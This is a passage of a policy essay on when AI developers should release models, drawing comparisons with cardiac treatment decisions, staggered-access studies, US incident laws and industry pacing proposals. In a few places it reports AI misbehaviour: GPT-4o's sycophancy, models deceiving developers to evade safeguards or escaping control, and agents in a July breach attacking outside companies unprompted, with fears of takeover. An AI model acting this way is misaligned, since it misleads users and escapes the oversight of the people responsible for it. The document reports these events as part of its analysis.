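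The testers' warning was vague. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. A developer can't cancel every update that feels odd to somebody, but the old model was working, so another week's delay would have done little harm. OpenAI could have used the week to ask the testers what bothered them and write a test for it. It could have built on its earlier discussions of sycophancy risk in GPT-4o and its ongoing research on emotional reliance.

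OpenAI rolled the update back quickly. It started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, and the company took three of them to notice the problem. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people could have received bad advice before the company acted.

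OpenAI promised several changes afterwards. It would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user ratings are good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback;
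- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because testers would no longer need numbers to stop a release, and OpenAI could not overrule them on good numbers alone. But these changes might not reveal a harm that builds up over a year. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because users could see it in a single conversation.

### Slow effects on people who use AI

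Two slow effects have received particular attention. People who talk to chatbots a great deal may become lonelier or more dependent, and professionals who rely on AI may lose skill. So far, the studies of both have been short compared with the time these harms would take to develop.

The largest randomised study of chatbot use and loneliness is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Compared with text, the voice versions seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Heavier users also tended to be lonelier, depend more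 on the chatbot and spend less time with other people.

That last finding is the most relevant to a developer, but the random assignment doesn't support it. The researchers chose each person's version of the chatbot but not how long the person used it beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can show how the versions compare but not whether using any of them makes people lonelier. It lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for people to lose touch with friends.

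The evidence on skills is more worrying, though also incomplete. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel, looking only at examinations done without the tool. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of 6.0 percentage points, with a range from 1.6 to 10.5.

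If the tool caused this, it reduced experienced doctors' detection rate by a fifth within months. But the study did not assign examinations at random, so the doctors may have been busier in the second period, or may have used the tool for the patients most likely to have a growth and left the others for unassisted examinations. The P value was about 0.009, which would not meet the Haybittle-Peto threshold. This evidence alone does not justify removing a tool that helps doctors find growths, but hospitals should not ignore it, because they could cheaply run a better test by randomly choosing the days each doctor works without the tool.

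*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied learning rather than the loss of existing skills. The experiment randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a software library that was new to them. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without it, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the assistant reduced what people learned in that session. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up over months of ordinary work.

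### Using staggered access as a comparison

A developer that gives people access in stages can learn about slow effects with little extra effort if it chooses the order at random. Those still waiting then form a comparison group that differs from the first users only by chance. If the developer lets in the most eager applicants first, as companies often do, it can't tell the effect of the system from the effect of their eagerness.

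The comparison with people still waiting ends when the last of them get access, which may be long before a slow harm appears. The developer can keep a small random group waiting longer, though those people go without the benefit in the meantime. It can also compare early starters with late ones. If one group starts in January and the other in July, by the following January the developer can compare a year of use with six months. That can still reveal a harm that grows with use, but not one that reaches its full size in the first few weeks.

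Spillover can also shrink the measured difference between people with access and people still waiting. Suppose access raises the yearly rate of some problem from 2% to 3%, but 40% of the people still waiting use a rival's similar system. Their average rate will be 2.4%, so the measured difference will be 0.6 percentage points instead of 1. To detect that smaller difference as reliably, the developer needs almost three times as many people (1/0.6² = 2.8).

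Some effects spread even to people who use no AI, because colleagues share work and pupils copy from classmates. To measure these effects, the developer should give or withhold access by whole company or school, and compare the two groups. This needs more people, because members of one organisation resemble each other. If each company has 200 staff and the correlation between colleagues' results is 0.02, the study needs about five times as many people (1 + 199 × 0.02) as one that assigns access to individuals.

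Comparison groups don't work for some harms. If someone uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used program and attackers exploit it, organisations without access to the model suffer as much as those with it, so comparing the two groups won't show the model's effect. The developer then has to investigate individual attacks and compare the total number with earlier trends, which is weaker evidence.

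### A monitoring plan

A developer of the model that finds software flaws might watch for slow harm as well as fast harm. For example, engineers who leave the search to the model could gradually lose the ability to find flaws themselves, as the Polish doctors may have lost some of their skill.

| Part of the plan | Fast harm: misuse | Slow harm: lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Attempts to probe systems without permission, per million requests | Share of deliberately planted flaws that engineers find without the model |
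| Comparison group | Users whom the developer left on the previous version at random | Organisations still waiting for access, in random order |
| Review dates | Daily for a month, then weekly | Before access, then after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
| Accept no new users if | The rate is 25% above the comparison group's for three days | Engineers with access find 5 points fewer |
| Withdraw or change the model if | The P value is below 0.001, or one break-in causes serious damage | They find 10 points fewer, with a P value below 0.001 |
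| Who can stop it | The safety manager on duty | A named executive, after advice from an outside committee |

A single serious break-in is enough reason to withdraw the model, because more people could be harmed while statistics are gathered. If engineers are losing skill, it may be better to have them practise regularly without the model than to withdraw it, since withdrawal would leave them to work alone when they are least able to.

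The person who can stop the system should not have a bonus that depends on its growth. If the developer departs from the thresholds, it should write down why. It should also consider warnings that the plan doesn't cover, such as a tester's unease or an alarming study of a rival's system.

### What the incident-reporting laws would miss

US states have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law,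 SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

These duties suit sudden disasters. California's definition of an incident covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by a model that escapes control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

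A slow harm may never produce a single incident. If doctors at hundreds of hospitals each missed a few more growths, the extra cancers could far outnumber 50, but no developer would have an event to report. The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified either, since OpenAI described a change in the model's behaviour, not a catastrophe. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes no difference here, because the deadline is counted from when somebody recognises an incident. Illinois's audits could be more useful if the auditors asked developers to show comparisons between users and non-users and say when they had checked them.

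## Who decides, who bears the risk, and where the comparison fails

A heart patient choosing between angioplasty and bypass gets advice from both kinds of specialist and bears most of the risk. An AI developer usually decides when to release its own system, though much of the risk falls on people it never consulted. This difference and several others limit how far a developer can rely on the medical comparison.

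### How doctors and patients decide

For patients with complex disease, guidelines recommend that a heart team discuss the case. The team includes at least one cardiologist who performs angioplasty and one surgeon who performs bypass. The patient then hears the likely benefits and risks of each option and can refuse any of them. The team matters because each specialist knows their own procedure best and may earn money from it. A cardiologist who finds a blockage can often open it in the same session, before the patient has met a surgeon.

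In *Multivessel coronary disease should be treated with coronary artery bypass grafting*, Ghandakly and Bakaeen say the team should first ask whether surgery would be too dangerous. If it would, the patient should have drugs and perhaps angioplasty. If surgery is safe enough and the disease is simple, the team can consider angioplasty or a hybrid procedure. All other patients should have bypass.

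Even the first question leaves room for judgement. Ghandakly and Bakaeen cite a registry of 726 patients whom doctors considered unsuitable for surgery. The most common reason, given for 19%, was a lack of good vessels to use as grafts or attach them to. The surgeons call this reason subjective and point out that large referral centres often operate on patients whom other hospitals have turned down. They work at such a centre and may be too willing to operate, but they are probably right that a patient's options depend on who gives the advice.

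### The 2021 guideline dispute

Published evidence is meant to limit the influence of a doctor's specialty, but specialists can disagree about what the evidence shows. In 2021, three American heart organisations changed their advice on using bypass, rather than drugs alone, to help people with stable disease in several coronary arteries live longer. Earlier guidelines had given bypass a Class 1 recommendation (doctors should do it). The 2021 guideline kept Class 1 for patients whose hearts pumped very weakly, but lowered it to 2a for those with mild or moderate weakness and to 2b ("may be reasonable") for those with normal pumping.

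The main reason, according to Bittl (2024) in *Phoenix rising*, is that the old advice relied on trials pooled in 1994, in which only 26% of patients took aspirin and 66% took beta blockers, which slow the heart. The 2021 committee concluded that drug treatment in those trials was negligible, so they did not prove that bypass would beat modern drugs. The committee also cited ISCHEMIA, a trial that randomly assigned 5,179 patients to start with either drugs or an invasive approach, and a pooled analysis of 14 trials in which routine procedures did not improve survival.

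Surgeons objected that the newer trials had barely tested bypass. According to Ghandakly and Bakaeen, only 24% of the patients in ISCHEMIA's invasive group had bypass, and the median follow-up was 3.2 years, which is short for a treatment whose benefits come late. Surgeons restored full blood flow in only 36% of the bypass patients, little more than half the rate in SYNTAX. In the pooled analysis, 16% of the patients who had a procedure had bypass, and half the trials included no bypass patients. Bakaeen and two colleagues also checked the four studies behind the 2b rating. Two had found that bypass prolonged life, and the other two were not designed to compare it with drugs. The two main American associations of chest surgeons did not endorse the guideline.

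Each side has found a real weakness in the other's evidence. The old trials probably exaggerate the benefit of bypass today, and the new ones include too few bypass patients to measure it. A committee therefore must judge which weakness is worse. The European Society of Cardiology reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 and kept its Class 1 recommendation for three-vessel disease, regardless of how well the heart pumps.

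We can't tell from the surgeons' objections alone whether they reflect expertise or self-interest, since both would lead surgeons to defend surgery. But each side had to publish its reasons, so a patient or an outside doctor can check them. An AI developer could get some of the same benefit by asking one person to argue for release and another for holding, and publishing both arguments with the decision.

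### Who decides on an AI release

A developer's senior executives normally make the decision, sometimes after advice from a safety committee whose members also work for the company. Users can decline the product but have little say in when it comes out. People who never use it have no say unless a government acts for them.

The US government became more involved in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The order didn't require licensing, but called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But the same month, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions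 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) therefore describes US practice as de facto licensing.

That description fits the incentives, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best model within hours has good reason to ask permission, even if no law requires it. But a formal licensing system would normally have published requirements and a right of appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, whereas anyone can read and criticise a heart guideline.

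The government has also asked companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, but a White House group has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

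Some members of Congress want binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Power over releases | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Would turn current practice into a formal licensing system |
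| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government can block a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some harm to third parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

Supporters of binding rules argue that developers have too much at stake to set their own. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits.

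A regulator has a bias too. People will blame it if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the software flaws that go unfixed because it delayed a useful model. It may therefore be too cautious, while a developer with sales to gain may be too hasty. A heart team deals with this kind of problem by including both specialties. A licensing agency could do something similar by making one official responsible for estimating the harm from each delay.

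### Where the comparison needs changing

#### Consent

A patient who agrees to bypass surgery accepts its risks in return for its benefits. A model's users can do the same if the developer describes the risks clearly. But if attackers use the model to steal a hospital's records, the patients whose records are stolen never agreed to that risk.

Holding a system back can also hurt people who never agreed to the delay. Patients at another hospital may suffer because defenders without the model missed a flaw. Lack of consent therefore favours delay only if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people think it is, though they disagree about how much worse.

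Individual consent cannot work for everyone a model might affect, so a developer should drop the comparison to patient consent for people who are not its users. The nearest substitute is a public rule made by a government that voters can remove. It is a weak substitute for people in other countries, who face many of the same risks but have no vote.

#### One patient and a whole society

A doctor can weigh benefits against harms because the same patient receives both. Suppose a release is worth 100 units to customers, who pay the developer 30, and does 60 units of harm to other people. The benefit exceeds the harm, but the people harmed receive none of the benefit. The developer would gain the same 30 units even if the harm were 200.

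Liability changes that incentive. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. If the developer had to pay for all 60 units of harm, releasing the model would lose it 30, so it would hold the model back even though the release would do more good than harm overall. Full liability can therefore cause too much delay, because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

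The nine questions still work here if the developer lists gains and losses separately for each group. If it cannot compensate the people who would lose, it has a reason to delay or narrow the release.

#### Failures that strike everywhere at once

If an operation kills 1% of patients, about ten will die in a hospital that treats 1,000. Doctors can notice the first few deaths and stop. Now suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of a fault that would harm all of its million users on the same day. Each user also faces a 1% risk of harm, but the developer will probably see no harm, and if the fault occurs, it will be too late to protect anyone.

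This favours delay, because a good early record is weak evidence about such a fault. The developer should set a separate limit on the chance of a shared failure, one that ordinary benefits cannot offset. If the failure could permanently harm a whole society, we should not use the medical comparison to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a surgical patient risks only their own life.

#### A system with no record

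Doctors who recommend bypass can draw on results from thousands of earlier patients. A new AI model is closer to the first coronary angioplasty in 1977, when nobody knew how long the artery would stay open.

Earlier models provide some evidence, but there are few of them. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, it can be 95% confident only that the risk per release is below about 14%, and that limit applies to the next model only if it resembles the last 20.

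When a new model has no track record, the developer has reason to delay release if tests can supply some of the missing evidence, and to start with a small release if only use can supply it. The developer can still use the template but should treat the new model as an experimental procedure, which surgeons usually try on a few patients who know that it is experimental.

#### Capability that keeps growing

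An AI release can raise the stakes of the next release, whereas operating on one patient doesn't make the next patient's disease more dangerous. Revenue from the first release pays for larger models, and the released model may help build them.

This growth can favour releasing a single model quickly, since a held model soon becomes outdated, but it can favour delay across the whole series, because safety researchers need time to keep up. The template covers one release at a time, so a developer also needs a plan for how quickly to move from each model to the next. Without one, the developer could make a reasonable decision about every model and still reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards were ready.

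#### Rivals that may not wait

A surgeon who postpones an operation doesn't expect another surgeon to operate on the patient without permission, but a developer that holds a model may find that a rival releases a similar one. If four rivals each have a 30% chance of releasing one during the hold, and they decide independently, the chance that none will is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below are one developer's gains from each combination of its own choice and its rival's. The rival faces the same choice.

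| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 80 | 30 |
| Developer releases | 100 | 50 |

Releasing is better for the developer whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both release and get 50, although both would get 80 if they waited. A penalty of 25 for early release would reduce the payoffs in the bottom row to 75 and 25, so waiting would be better whatever the rival did. This is the main argument for a rule that binds every developer.

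Anthropic concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thinks this is impossible. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he says Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk did respond favourably to a proposal for a slowdown in September, though he gave up nothing by saying so.

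Developers sometimes pause alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach in July, and Anthropic held back new models in November. Such pauses are easier when they are short and have an obvious cause.

A rival is a reason to release sooner only if the rival's release would cause the same harm anyway, or if the developer's model would help prevent that harm. If the rival's model is weaker or better protected, holding can still prevent harm. A developer can adjust the template by counting only the difference its own decision makes. But a government can't use that adjustment to decide how fast the whole industry should move, because every developer could correctly conclude that it would achieve little by being the only one to wait.

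### Proposals to pace the whole industry

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Two detailed proposals followed.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four options. They would apply to development as well as release, so a company couldn't avoid them by not releasing a model.

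| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the most capable models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth less |
| Allow only older models to help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
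| Limit the risk each company may create | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Companies can put pressure on the assessors, and a government can misuse their judgements |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best option if the government can run it well, because a company could then move faster by becoming safer. The group acknowledges that its example limit of 1% is extremely high. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 42% within 18 months and 60% within 30. A monthly limit therefore has to fall over time or be combined with a limit on total risk.

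The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States. If American companies stopped, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers currently learn from American models and methods. If the United States slowed down alone, it could therefore gain about a year at most, while an international agreement might gain several years or even decades. These estimates are judgements, and a government that relied on them would need to watch China's progress closely and be ready to change its plans.

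*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

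Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the July breach a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

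In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposed laws that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on AI self-improvement. He also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. But he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

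In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the answer. Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and a limit on everyone's progress could protect its lead. As with the surgeons, a financial interest is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it. Outside evaluators and binding laws would reduce Amodei's control, though he would still have helped to choose the rules.

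The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could create severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids slowing progress before there is evidence of danger. But the AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

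Somebody also has to give up the computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from work on more capable models. In his main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive over 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. Customers lose less service if the computing power comes from capability research instead, provided they would gain little extra service once that research ended. These percentages, like those in Gan's model of risk ceilings, are illustrations, not forecasts.

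### The case for adapting society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both the companies racing ahead and many of their critics pay too much attention to capability. Kapoor and colleagues expect capability to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine most of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody makes the trials faster.

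They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when a developer's safeguards fail. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected protection against AI risks. On this view, a release date matters less than whether hospitals have backups and software maintainers can repair flaws quickly. Project Glasswing supports the point about repairs, since Anthropic's models found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them.

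The argument is weaker for sudden attacks, because a criminal can start using a new model the same day, while a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI. The takeover of computers that Amodei fears would not have to wait for institutions to change. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI research will soon be automated, partly because AI agents in their tests produced papers that expert reviewers rejected. If they are right, society has more time to prepare, but existing models can already help attackers.

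Resilience and delay can also support each other. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and Sam Altman has suggested pacing development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. The benefit depends on how people use that time. Suppose maintainers have 1,000 serious flaws to repair and fix 50 a month. A three-month hold would leave 850 open at release, and a six-month hold would leave 700. If the developer paid for enough help to double that rate, a three-month hold would also leave 700, and defenders would have the model three months sooner.
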